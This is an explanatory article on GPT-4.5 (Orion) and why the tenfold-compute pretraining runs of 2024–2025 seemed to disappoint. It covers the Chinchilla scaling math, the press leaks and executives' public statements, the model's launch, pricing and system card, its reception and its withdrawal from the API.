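# GPT-4.5 and the largest pretraining runs of 2024–2025: why the returns disappointed

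## What is pretraining, and why was ten times more of it expected to help?

GPT-4.5 is a large language model that OpenAI released in February 2025 and withdrew from its developer interface less than five months later. In 2024 and 2025, several AI companies trained large language models with roughly ten times the computing power used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Many people who tried the new models thought they improved less than the expense had led them to expect.

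Most of the extra computing power went into pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage in building a language model. The argument for using it there was based on a formula for how well a model guesses the next word.

### Predicting the next token

During pretraining, a model works through a huge body of text, predicting each token (a word or piece of a word) as it goes. Greene (2026) describes the process in *Compression and Intelligence*. Developers start with a network whose parameters, or adjustable numbers, are random. They feed it a sequence of text and have it assign a probability to each token given the tokens before it. They measure how far the predictions missed the actual text, then adjust the parameters to make that text more probable. Developers hope that regularities the model learns from one text will help it predict the next.

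Loss measures how poorly a model predicts each next word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose (these probabilities are invented) that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.10 after "I", "like" 0.25 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like". The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 2.30, 1.39 and 3.91, and their average, 2.53, is the loss on this sentence. Lower is better, and a model that gave each correct word a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

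Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Here it comes to 12.6, so the model was about as uncertain as if it had been picking evenly among 12.6 tokens. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.04 instead of 0.02, the loss would fall to 2.30 and the perplexity to 10. Since the two numbers carry the same information, people often call the loss "log-perplexity".

A good predictor is also a good compressor, because a token takes fewer bits to store when the model gives it a higher probability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, builds on this equivalence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), where he describes most methods in modern AI as harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a compressor on a very large corpus. Prediction might require more than grammar, since a model needs some understanding of a proof to give a high probability to the right next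 line.

Developers measure loss on text held out of training. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that the score shifts with the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens), the training method and the dataset. Two losses are comparable only if these conditions match, so if one company reports a loss of 1.8 and another reports 1.9, it may be impossible to judge from those figures which model is better.

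### Base models, post-training and reasoning models

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given a question, it may answer, or it may write five more questions in the same style, since both are plausible continuations. Post-training is everything developers do to the model after pretraining. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) defines it as the set of techniques that make base models more useful for downstream tasks, and lists three main methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from judgments about which of several answers is better. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

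Raschka's division of labor between the stages is that pretraining equips a model with knowledge and post-training lets the model get at it.

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems also produced reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. The AI Futures Project's *Making sense of OpenAI's models* estimates that OpenAI began training its base models this way around 2023 or 2024. The first results to reach the public were o1-preview and then o1. OpenAI described pretraining and reasoning as complementary ways of improving AI. Its *Introducing GPT-4.5* presents the new model, which answers without reasoning first, as a step forward in pretraining.

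When the companies were planning their largest runs, though, "more compute" and "more pretraining" meant practically the same thing. Until about September 2024, most language models received around 100 times as much compute in pretraining as in post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development.)

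### Counting the compute

The unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation such as one addition or one multiplication. A rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Running one token forward through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about four more, for a total of six. The rule is approximate, but when Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) checked it against a fuller count on six models in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the two agreed to within about 10 percent.

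A model's active parameters are the ones it uses to process a given token. In a dense model, that is all of them. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a selected part of the network, so its total parameter count can be far larger than its active count.

By the rule, training a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 21.2 trillion tokens takes 6 × (1 × 10^12) × (21.2 × 10^12), or about 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP. Hoffmann and colleagues listed this combination as a projection in 2022, when it was far out of reach. Their largest new model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a two-hundredth as much.

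### The Chinchilla formula

A developer with ten times the compute can spend it on a bigger model, more text, or both. Under the 2020 scaling laws, the best split was 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues at Google's DeepMind trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion, or roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent and Gopher 60.0 percent.

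The rule of thumb that followed is about 20 training tokens per parameter. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. A company that expects to run a model for millions of users may prefer to train a smaller model on far more text, because a smaller model is cheaper to run.

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

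L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The published constants, fitted in 2022 to the models and text of that time, are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. The first term, E, is the loss a perfect predictor would still have, because text is not fully predictable. The second is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for training it on a finite amount of text. Only the second and third terms can shrink, and their sum is the reducible loss.

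How much does ten times the compute take off? Compute is fixed at 6ND, so more parameters mean fewer tokens. Raising N by 1 percent lowers the second term by about α percent, and the matching 1 percent cut in D raises the third by about β percent. At the best split these two effects cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The two terms therefore stay in a fixed ratio at every budget, so they shrink at the same rate. If N grows as compute to the power a, then D grows as compute to the power 1 − a, and equal shrinkage requires αa = β(1 − a). That gives a = β/(α + β), about 0.45. The reducible loss then falls as compute to the power −αβ/(α + β), which is −0.154 with the published constants. Ten times more compute, split in the best way, multiplies the reducible loss by 10^−0.154, or 0.70, which is a reduction of about 30 percent.

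Thirty percent sounds like a lot, but most of the loss is not reducible. The published formula gives these values at the best split:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 0.315 | 2.005 | 7.43 |
| 10^24 | 0.221 | 1.911 | 6.76 |
| 10^25 | 0.155 | 1.845 | 6.33 |
| 10^26 | 0.109 | 1.799 | 6.04 |
| 10^27 | 0.077 | 1.767 | 5.85 |

Going from 10^25 to 10^26 lowers the total loss by 0.046, or 2.5 percent. (The absolute values belong to DeepMind's 2022 dataset and tokenizer. They are not estimates for any OpenAI model.)

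The original fit was flawed because the fitting procedure stopped too early, as DeepMind's researchers later confirmed, and rounding β to 0.28 made the error worse. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and refitted the formula, getting E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. The original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the refit gives about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla. The correction changes little for a tenfold increase, which now cuts reducible loss by 34 percent instead of 30, though with a higher floor (E) the total loss falls by less than 2 percent.

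A bigger worry is how far the 2022 predictions had to be extrapolated. Chinchilla was the largest run that tested them, and 10^26 FLOP is more than 100 times the compute it used. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledged significant uncertainty in extrapolating that far, and they saw signs of curvature that their formula leaves out. The formula also assumes that the supply of fresh text grows with the model.

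### From loss to usefulness

The formula predicts a model's loss. It doesn't predict whether the model can fix a bug or write a decent letter, and a given drop in loss doesn't improve those abilities by a fixed amount.

Researchers had good reason to think that small changes in loss mattered. Chinchilla had a perplexity of 7.16 on Wikitext103, a standard test text, while Gopher had 7.75. This difference of only 0.08 in loss accompanied the gain of more than seven points on MMLU. Hoffmann and colleagues advise caution with the perplexity comparison, because Chinchilla's larger training set may have contained some of the test text. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, still calls loss an excellent research tool in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), noting that researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

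But that forecast covers only pretraining, and a product's quality also depends on post-training. A model can therefore become much more useful with little change in its loss. OpenAI's published loss figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, and Don't Worry About the Vase attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period to post-training and reasoning.

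Many researchers long considered direct predictions of test scores noisy and unreliable. For *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, however, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and fitted a curve from training compute to accuracy on each of twelve benchmarks. The curves predicted the scores of held-out runs, up to 6.7 times larger, to within about two percentage points on average. But each benchmark needed its own constants, and on some of them accuracy followed an S-shape, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. A tenfold increase in compute can therefore produce a large jump on one test and almost nothing on another, depending on where the model already is on each curve.

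### Half a generation

Expectations in 2023 and 2024 came at least as much from experience as from the formula. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI had increased training compute by around 100 times with each whole-number generation of GPT until GPT-5, which did not follow this pattern. The rule of six gives about 3 × 10^23 FLOP for GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying that by 100 gives about 3 × 10^25, and a further tenfold increase gives about 3 × 10^26.

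The previous hundredfold increase in compute, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, brought benchmark gains that Epoch AI describes as dramatic. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI had even forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems by extrapolating from runs with as little as a thousandth of the compute. Two tenfold increases make a hundredfold one, so a tenfold increase is half of such a step, and the name GPT-4.5 suggests half a generation beyond GPT-4. A reader who remembered the previous jump could reasonably expect about half as large a gain.

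The Chinchilla formula predicted smaller gains. With the published constants, a hundredfold increase in compute removes about 51 percent of the reducible loss. The next tenfold increase removes 30 percent of what is left, or about 15 percent of the original amount. So even if everything went to plan, the tenfold increase after GPT-4 should have reduced loss by a bit under a third as much as the hundredfold increase before it.

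GPT-3's developers had also trained it on too little text for its size, fewer than two tokens per parameter. By the formula, its reducible loss was about 0.31, while the best split of the same compute between parameters and text would have given 0.26. Later developers could get this one-time improvement by using more text per parameter.

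## What was reported about the new models before GPT-4.5 came out?

In March 2024 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the next model would improve on GPT-4 by as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The Algorithmic Bridge, an AI newsletter, criticized him for that forecast later that year. In May 2024 he told his staff to expect a significantly better model from a training run then under way. OpenAI called that model Orion internally and released it as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

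Altman made the March forecast in public. Outsiders learned of the May forecast only because someone told reporters about it, and they learned most of what they knew about Orion before its release the same way.

### A launch date and a denial

In early October 2024 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told CNBC that the next model would be "an order of magnitude bigger". Later that month The Verge, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI planned to launch Orion by December. Altman replied on X with "fake news out of control". An OpenAI spokesperson then told The Verge that Orion would not come out that year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024). The Verge also reported that OpenAI had not decided whether to call Orion GPT-5.

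### The reports of November 2024

On November 9, The Information published "OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows", by Stephanie Palazzolo, Erin Woo and Amir Efrati. According to extracts in The Obsolete Newsletter, some OpenAI employees who had used or tested Orion thought it was better than earlier models, but that the improvement was "far smaller" than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. One employee thought it was better at language tasks but might not beat older models at coding. It might also cost more to run than OpenAI's other recent models.

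Many people repeated the article's claim that Orion had reached GPT-4's level after only 20 percent of its training, though some retellings changed the figure. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, for example, has "one-quarter". Dataconomy took the 20 percent figure as a bad sign, reasoning that the early stages of training bring the largest improvements and that the other 80 percent was unlikely to add much.

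The Chinchilla formula doesn't support that reading. Suppose Orion had ten times GPT-4's compute, OpenAI split each model's compute optimally between parameters and training text, and the text was of similar quality. Orion would then have about 2.8 times GPT-4's parameters, and a fifth of the way through training it would have read about 0.7 times as much text as GPT-4 read in total. With the published constants, Orion would match GPT-4's loss after about 13 percent of the run, and roughly three-quarters of its final lead would come after the 20 percent mark. A real run would probably draw level somewhat later, because developers usually shrink the size of each adjustment toward the end of training, which lowers the loss further. Reaching GPT-4's level at 20 percent is therefore about what the scaling law predicts. It is weak evidence either way, especially since none of the retellings explains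 how OpenAI's staff measured "GPT-4's level".

Reuters followed on Monday with *OpenAI and rivals seek new path to smarter AI* (Hu and Tong, 2024), which cited three unnamed people familiar with private matters. They described delays and disappointing results at major AI companies trying to outdo GPT-4. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its former chief scientist, also told Reuters that the 2010s were "the age of scaling" and that the field was now "back in the age of wonder and discovery". The article's stronger claim, that results from scaling up pretraining have "plateaued", is the reporters' paraphrase of what he told them.

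Sutskever had been one of the earliest and most influential believers in scaling, so his change of emphasis carried weight. But he had left OpenAI in May, around the time Altman was telling staff that Orion was still in training, and he probably never saw the finished model from the inside. The Obsolete Newsletter also pointed out that his new company, Safe Superintelligence, had far less money than its competitors, so it stood to gain if people stopped believing that the largest training run would win.

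On Wednesday Bloomberg published the fullest account of that week, which NDTV reprinted. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training in September and that Orion had missed the company's performance target. As of late summer it did poorly on coding questions that it had not seen in training, which the two people blamed partly on a shortage of code to train on. They also did not consider it as big a step as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That is a harsher verdict than The Information's, because GPT-3.5 was already a good deal better than GPT-3. (Bloomberg reported trouble with the next large models at Google and Anthropic as well.)

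The coding complaint was about a model that had not yet finished its first round of training. When Bloomberg's article appeared, OpenAI was still putting Orion through months of post-training, which can improve coding a great deal. But one of Bloomberg's sources said that Orion was still not good enough to release, and that OpenAI was unlikely to release it before early 2025.

### "There is no wall"

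Altman responded publicly on November 14, the day after Bloomberg's article, by posting "there is no wall" on X. O'Toole (2024), in *AI Quotation of the Year*, interprets the post as a statement that AI would keep advancing toward superhuman ability and beyond. Business Insider's *Sam Altman says 'there is no wall'* (2024) treats it as an apparent response to fears of a slowdown. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had already used the image in his March 2022 essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". Altman did not mention Orion or pretraining, and he could have posted this even if he believed the leaks, provided he expected progress to come from reasoning models instead.

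Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a longer answer in an interview released on the same Monday as the Reuters article. He said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei* that people had predicted a barrier at every stage of scaling, and that each time researchers had found a way around it or more scaling had overcome it. He thought scaling would probably continue, but admitted that he had "nothing but inductive inference" to go on. He said developers could run out of data, or models could stop improving for reasons nobody understands, in which case the remedy might be a new architecture or training method. He recalled that some earlier plateaus had come from numerical problems in training and had ended once researchers fixed them. He had seen "no evidence" so far that the field needed such a fix.

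Amodei was firmer later that month, when he told founders and investors at a conference in San Francisco that nothing he had seen led him to expect a slowdown, according to Newcomer's *Our Biggest Takeaways from Cerebral Valley*. Earlier the same day, Alexandr Wang, whose company Scale AI supplies training data, told the same audience that pretraining on huge amounts of internet data had "genuinely hit a wall", but that progress in AI had not.

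Wang and Amodei only partly disagreed, because Wang was talking about one method and Amodei mostly about whether better models would keep arriving. In December, Amodei's co-founder Jack Clark came close to saying both things, in a passage that Willison (2024) quoted. Clark granted that the talk of a wall was true in a "very narrow sense", because larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. He thought it was false in a larger sense, since companies could now also scale the compute a model uses while answering. He thus conceded much of what the anonymous employees had been saying about Orion, but disputed the conclusion that AI as a whole was slowing.

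Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, had already made a similar argument based on cost. At a TED conference in October, he asked whether companies were really going to train models for hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said that "at some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down". He proposed letting models think for longer instead. In his earlier research on poker, he said, 20 seconds of thinking per hand had helped a program as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Poker is a much narrower problem than language, so the ratio can't be applied to language models, but the result helps explain why someone at OpenAI could be pessimistic about ever-larger pretraining runs and still optimistic about AI.

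Nearly everyone who spoke under their own name had a financial interest in whether AI had hit a wall. Altman and Amodei needed investors to pay for larger computing clusters. Jensen Huang, who also dismissed the worry in *Nvidia's boss dismisses fears that AI has hit a wall* (2024), runs Nvidia, which sells the chips. They may still have been right, but none of them published a measurement in reply to the leaks.

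### Sutskever on the end of pretraining

On December 13, Sutskever spoke in Vancouver at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. "Pre-training as we know it will unquestionably end," he said. He argued that compute keeps growing through better hardware, better algorithms and larger clusters, while data does not, "because we have but one internet". He called data the fossil fuel of AI and said the field had reached "peak data" (CEOInterviews, *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*).

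Sutskever was making a forecast about a limited resource, and he gave no figures on how well any recent model had done. He also said that existing data could still take AI further, according to *OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever says the way AI is built is about to change*. His view that the method would have to change at some point is compatible with one more tenfold increase in scale bringing worthwhile gains.

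On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, Sutskever put the age of scaling at roughly 2020 to 2025 and called 2012 to 2020 an age of research, although a year earlier he had told Reuters that the 2010s were the age of scaling. He thought that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything, and he allowed that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pretraining. He later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025). Taken together, his statements are milder than the claim they are often cited to support, that pretraining had stopped working.

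### The Wall Street Journal's account

Just before Christmas 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's GPT-5 project was late and very expensive. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around the middle of the year. OpenAI had made at least two large training runs, each costing around half a billion dollars in computing. Each time, new problems arose and the results fell short of what researchers wanted, according to the extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*.

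The Journal's sources traced the trouble to mid-2023, when OpenAI tested a new design for Orion in a training run called Arrakis. The run went slowly, which suggested that a full-sized one would take extremely long and cost too much. OpenAI adjusted the design, looked for better data and tried some smaller runs in early 2024. In May it began another large run, which it expected to last through November. After it started, researchers discovered that the training text was less varied than they had thought, a problem the smaller runs had not revealed. They had spent too much to start over, so they added new data mid-run.

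These details seem to conflict with some of the earlier reporting. Bloomberg's sources said the initial training ended in September, not November, so either the run finished early or the two groups of sources were referring to different stages. The descriptions of Arrakis are harder to reconcile. Fortune (2023), relaying an earlier story in The Information, described it as a model meant to make ChatGPT cheaper to run, which OpenAI scrapped by mid-2023 because it did not meet expectations. The accounts agree that Arrakis disappointed, and the two descriptions could both be true if the cheaper design was also the one OpenAI hoped to use for Orion.

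If the Journal's sources were right about the data, though, Orion was not a good test of the scaling law. The law assumes that a larger run gets more text of the same quality, so a model trained for months on text with too little variety should do worse than the law predicts, even if the law is correct.

By January 2025 OpenAI's own staff were trying to calm the excitement, which had shifted to rumors of superintelligence. Altman asked fans to lower their expectations. Brown wrote that there was "lots of vague AI hype" and that many research problems remained unsolved, Fortune (2025) reported.

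### How much could the leaks show?

Several of the leaked claims later proved correct, so at least some of the sources were well placed. OpenAI released Orion early in 2025, as Bloomberg's source had predicted, and charged far more for it than for GPT-4o, its standard model at the time. There was also public evidence of disappointing returns. Timothy B. Lee, in Understanding AI's *Are transformer-based foundation models running out of steam?*, noted that Google and Anthropic had updated their small and medium-sized models in 2024 but not their largest ones, which would be odd if they had found bigger models to be much better.

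The number of independent sources is less clear. Bloomberg cited two people about Orion, and Reuters cited three about the whole industry. Some may have spoken to both, and disappointed employees may have been more willing to talk than satisfied ones.

The larger problem is that the reports compared Orion with people's expectations, which came from the hundredfold increase in compute between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Employees who remembered that jump would have called the improvement from a tenfold increase "far smaller" even if the run had gone to plan. An outsider would have needed both Orion's loss and OpenAI's prediction of it to tell whether the run had failed or people had expected too much, and no one leaked either figure.

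### Was Orion meant to be GPT-5?

On February 12, 2025, Altman announced that GPT-4.5 was the model OpenAI had called Orion and would be the company's last without a chain of thought (Fortune, 2025). Two weeks later, on the day of the release, two former OpenAI employees told Fortune that the company had originally intended Orion to be GPT-5. *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5* (Kahn, 2025) adds that the model never showed the across-the-board improvement needed for that name.

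Other reporting supports this. The Journal had described GPT-5 as the project's official name two months earlier. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares to launch GPT-5, but big leaps are unlikely*, The Information reported in August 2025 that OpenAI had developed Orion as the direct successor to GPT-4o but released it as GPT-4.5 because the gains were too small.

The main reason to doubt the former employees' account is that, under OpenAI's earlier naming pattern, a tenfold increase would naturally have been called "4.5" from the start. They could still be right if OpenAI planned a much larger run and had to settle for less, or if it planned a tenfold increase and hoped the result would be good enough for the bigger name. Friar's remark about an order of magnitude fits the second possibility better, at least by October 2024, though she didn't say whether she meant compute or parameters.

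OpenAI does not seem to have numbered its models strictly by compute. The Journal reported that executives would rely largely on gut feeling, or "vibes", to decide whether a model deserved to be called GPT-5. The GPT-5 that OpenAI released in August 2025 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

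## What did OpenAI release in February 2025, and how was it received and withdrawn?

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on February 27, 2025, and called it a "research preview". At first, only ChatGPT Pro subscribers, who paid $200 a month, and paying developers could use it. Developers had access through OpenAI's API, which lets other software send text to a model and receive an answer. Subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan had to wait until the following week, and large businesses and universities had to wait a week longer.

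Sam Altman explained the delay on X, writing that OpenAI had wanted to launch GPT-4.5 for Plus and Pro subscribers together, but that it was "a giant, expensive model" and the company was "out of GPUs", the chips that language models run on. He promised to add tens of thousands of GPUs the next week and hundreds of thousands soon after, according to VentureBeat. He also wrote that GPT-4.5 was the first model that felt to him like talking to a thoughtful person, and that its good advice had astonished him more than once. He warned that it was not a reasoning model and "won't crush benchmarks", though eleven months earlier he had forecast a jump as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

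### How OpenAI presented the model

In its launch post, OpenAI described two ways to make AI more capable. One was to scale up "unsupervised learning", which in practice means pretraining on raw text without labeled answers. This was supposed to give a model a more accurate picture of the world and better intuition. The other was to scale up reasoning. OpenAI listed GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 as products of the first method, and o1 and o3-mini as products of the second. It expected later systems to combine the two, with models like GPT-4.5 as the foundation.

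This gave OpenAI a way to explain why its largest model scored well below the much smaller o3-mini on math and science tests. OpenAI had been selling reasoning models for more than five months by then, so it hadn't made up the explanation for this release. But it was still asking customers to pay far more for a model that was worse at the kind of problem AI companies most liked to advertise.

OpenAI suggested using GPT-4.5 for writing, coaching, brainstorming and coding projects with many steps. It wrote that the model was "not a replacement for GPT-4o" because it took so much computing power to run. OpenAI also said on launch day that it hadn't decided whether to keep GPT-4.5 in the API in the long term.

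OpenAI did not publish the number of parameters, the architecture or the training data, as *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* points out. The nearest it came to giving the size of the training run was a remark that every new order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left the company, was more direct. After trying GPT-4.5 for a few days before its release, he wrote that it had received ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. Outside experts guessed that it had as many as 4 or 5 trillion parameters, against perhaps 1.8 trillion for GPT-4, Kahn reported. That would make it 2.2 to 2.8 times as large, somewhat less than the 3.2 times that DeepMind's rule of growing parameters and text equally gives for ten times the compute. (With guesses this rough, the gap means little.)

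Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for GPT-4.5, compared with $2.50 and $10 for GPT-4o. That made GPT-4.5 30 times as expensive for input and 15 times as expensive for output. Even o1 cost only $15 and $60. VentureBeat printed an output price of $180 for GPT-4.5, but this looks like a mistake because the other accounts of the launch give $150, and Kahn's statement that GPT-4.5 cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o fits only the lower figure.

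In *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*, Willison (2025) had the model summarize a Hacker News discussion of its own release, which had 324 comments at the time. The discussion came to about 26,000 tokens and the summary to about 1,200. The summary took 154 seconds and cost $2.11. The same number of tokens would have cost about 8 cents at GPT-4o's prices.

### "Not a frontier model"

OpenAI publishes a system card with each major model, describing how it trained the model and the results of its safety tests. In an early version of the card for GPT-4.5, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", meaning that it was not at the leading edge of what AI could do. In the same sentence, OpenAI called it the company's largest language model and said it improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency "by more than 10x". OpenAI added that the model had no major new capabilities compared with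 the company's reasoning models, and that it did worse than o1 and o3-mini on most tests for dangerous abilities.

The public saw this version before OpenAI's livestream and launch post, according to Interconnects' *GPT-4.5*. VentureBeat called it a leak, while Kahn reported that OpenAI itself had published the line and deleted it hours later. The final card omitted the line, which an OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat had turned out to be inaccurate.

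The spokesperson apparently didn't say which part was wrong. The claim about size can't have been the error, because OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* still calls the model "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet". That leaves the frontier label and the efficiency figure. Whether the efficiency figure was wrong matters for judging the returns on the training run. "Computational efficiency" would normally refer to how much compute a developer needs to reach a given loss. A tenfold improvement in efficiency, on top of ten times the compute, would have been equivalent to training GPT-4 with a hundred times its compute. That is a full generation by OpenAI's old numbering, and the modest results would then be much harder to explain. More likely, someone at OpenAI misreported a tenfold increase in compute as one in efficiency, which would also explain the correction. But the figure had already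 spread, and at least one developer on X cited it in the model's favor.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the other half of the sentence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, reported in *On GPT-4.5* that Ord had pointed out how odd it was to deny frontier status to the largest model OpenAI had ever trained. Mowshowitz said the wording mattered because OpenAI had made safety commitments that applied only to frontier models, and it could excuse itself from them by declaring such a model "not frontier." He asked OpenAI to state officially that GPT-4.5 was a frontier model and that any future model trained with more compute than its predecessors would automatically count as one.

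OpenAI's label was defensible if "frontier" refers to what a model can do at release, since o1 was already more capable in the areas that worried safety researchers. Ord's objection makes more sense if one considers what developers might do with the model next. Mowshowitz also asked what would happen once OpenAI built a reasoning system on top of GPT-4.5. Despite the label, OpenAI ran its usual safety evaluations on the model, and two outside organizations, METR and Apollo Research, also examined it.

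OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 as a medium risk overall on a scale of low, medium, high and critical. Its rules allowed it to release models that scored medium or lower after safety measures. The ratings by category were:

| Category | Rating |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Medium |
| Persuasion | Medium |
| Cybersecurity | Low |
| Model autonomy | Low |

The weapons rating reflected OpenAI's finding that GPT-4.5 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. In cybersecurity, testers gave the model 12 attempts at each of more than 100 hacking challenges. It solved 53 percent of those at high-school level, 16 percent at college level and 2 percent at professional level. Mowshowitz noted that the two low ratings were a step down from those of the reasoning models. OpenAI thus rated its largest model less dangerous than some of its smaller ones,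 which suggests that its recent progress had come more from reasoning training than from size.

### Disappointment and admiration

Gary Marcus called GPT-4.5 "mostly a nothing burger" at 3:40 on the afternoon of its release, and said that scaling up data and compute was not a physical law. Mowshowitz thought this was far too early for anyone to have an informed opinion. But people with no history of predicting that scaling would hit a wall were also disappointed. The pseudonymous co-founder of Nous Research, a smaller AI developer, saw little improvement in general knowledge and coding scores after two years and a vast amount of new investment, and asked "what happened?" The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-4.5 Feels Like a Letdown But It's OpenAI's Biggest Bet Yet* called the model "expensive, slow, and outdated". "Outdated" was at least partly fair, because the model's training data ended in October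 2023, 16 months before its release.

Kahn concluded that OpenAI had lost its clear lead and that Anthropic was now in front. Anthropic had released Claude 3.7 Sonnet earlier the same week. The model could answer immediately or reason first, and it was better than GPT-4.5 at coding and far cheaper.

Eli Lifland, who forecasts AI progress, wrote that he now expected advanced AI to arrive later, provided his first impression of GPT-4.5 held up. He thought it was not much better than GPT-4o despite costing at least 15 times as much. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also moved his forecast back slightly, to a median of 2028. His reasons were mostly unrelated, though he said the apparent slowdown in pretraining had no doubt influenced him.

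Bob McGrew, previously OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that pretraining was not the best place to spend compute in 2025, because o1 was better than GPT-4.5 on most problems. He thought pretraining would become worthwhile again once the easy gains from reasoning had been used up.

Admirers mostly praised the model's writing and conversation. The economist Tyler Cowen said he was more positive than almost anyone else he had read. He saw GPT-4.5 as an attempt to improve aesthetics alone, which he considered about the hardest thing to improve, and said it had made him laugh more that week than any person had. Mowshowitz agreed about the aesthetics but had no doubt that OpenAI had hoped for improvement in every direction, and the leaks of late 2024 support him. He advised using GPT-4.5 where knowledge and taste mattered, and something else for reasoning or code. But Scott Wu, whose company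 Cognition makes a coding agent, reported massive improvements over o1 and GPT-4o in its internal tests.

Karpathy's reaction fell between the two camps. He recalled taking part in a hackathon two years earlier to find prompts on which GPT-4 clearly beat GPT-3.5. Such prompts existed, but "slam dunk" examples were hard to find. He had the same difficulty with GPT-4.5, which he found a little better at everything, but in ways that were hard to point to. When he asked the public to compare answers from GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o to five prompts, voters preferred GPT-4o's on four of them. He also said he no longer knew which measurements to trust, and so didn't really know how good any of the current models were.

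If, as his comparison suggests, even someone who knew both models well at first found GPT-4 only slightly better than its predecessor, then a similar first impression of GPT-4.5 was poor evidence that scaling had stopped working. But GPT-4 soon did well on benchmarks and proved useful in paid work, and by February 2025 developers had cheaper ways to improve on both.

These reactions don't fairly represent users, because they came mainly from people who post about AI on X, in the first few days, when many had seen only the price and the test scores. OpenAI's choice of which results to publish didn't help. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor, thought the company had missed an opportunity by publishing the usual coding and exam results when it could have measured critical thinking and idea generation.

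Altman said people were emailing OpenAI with unprecedented passion, asking it to promise never to stop offering GPT-4.5.

### Forty-six days to a retirement notice

OpenAI had not promised to keep GPT-4.5 in the API. On April 14 it announced that it would remove the model from the API, and it did so three months later. The withdrawal from ChatGPT followed a separate, much slower schedule. These dates come from the launch post and OpenAI's *Deprecations* page and *ChatGPT release notes*.

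| Date | API | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| February 27, 2025 | Launch for all paying developers | Launch for Pro subscribers |
| April 14, 2025 | Retirement notice | No change |
| July 14, 2025 | Shutdown | No change |
| August 7, 2025 | | GPT-5 becomes the default |
| August 12, 2025 | | GPT-4.5 available to Pro subscribers only |
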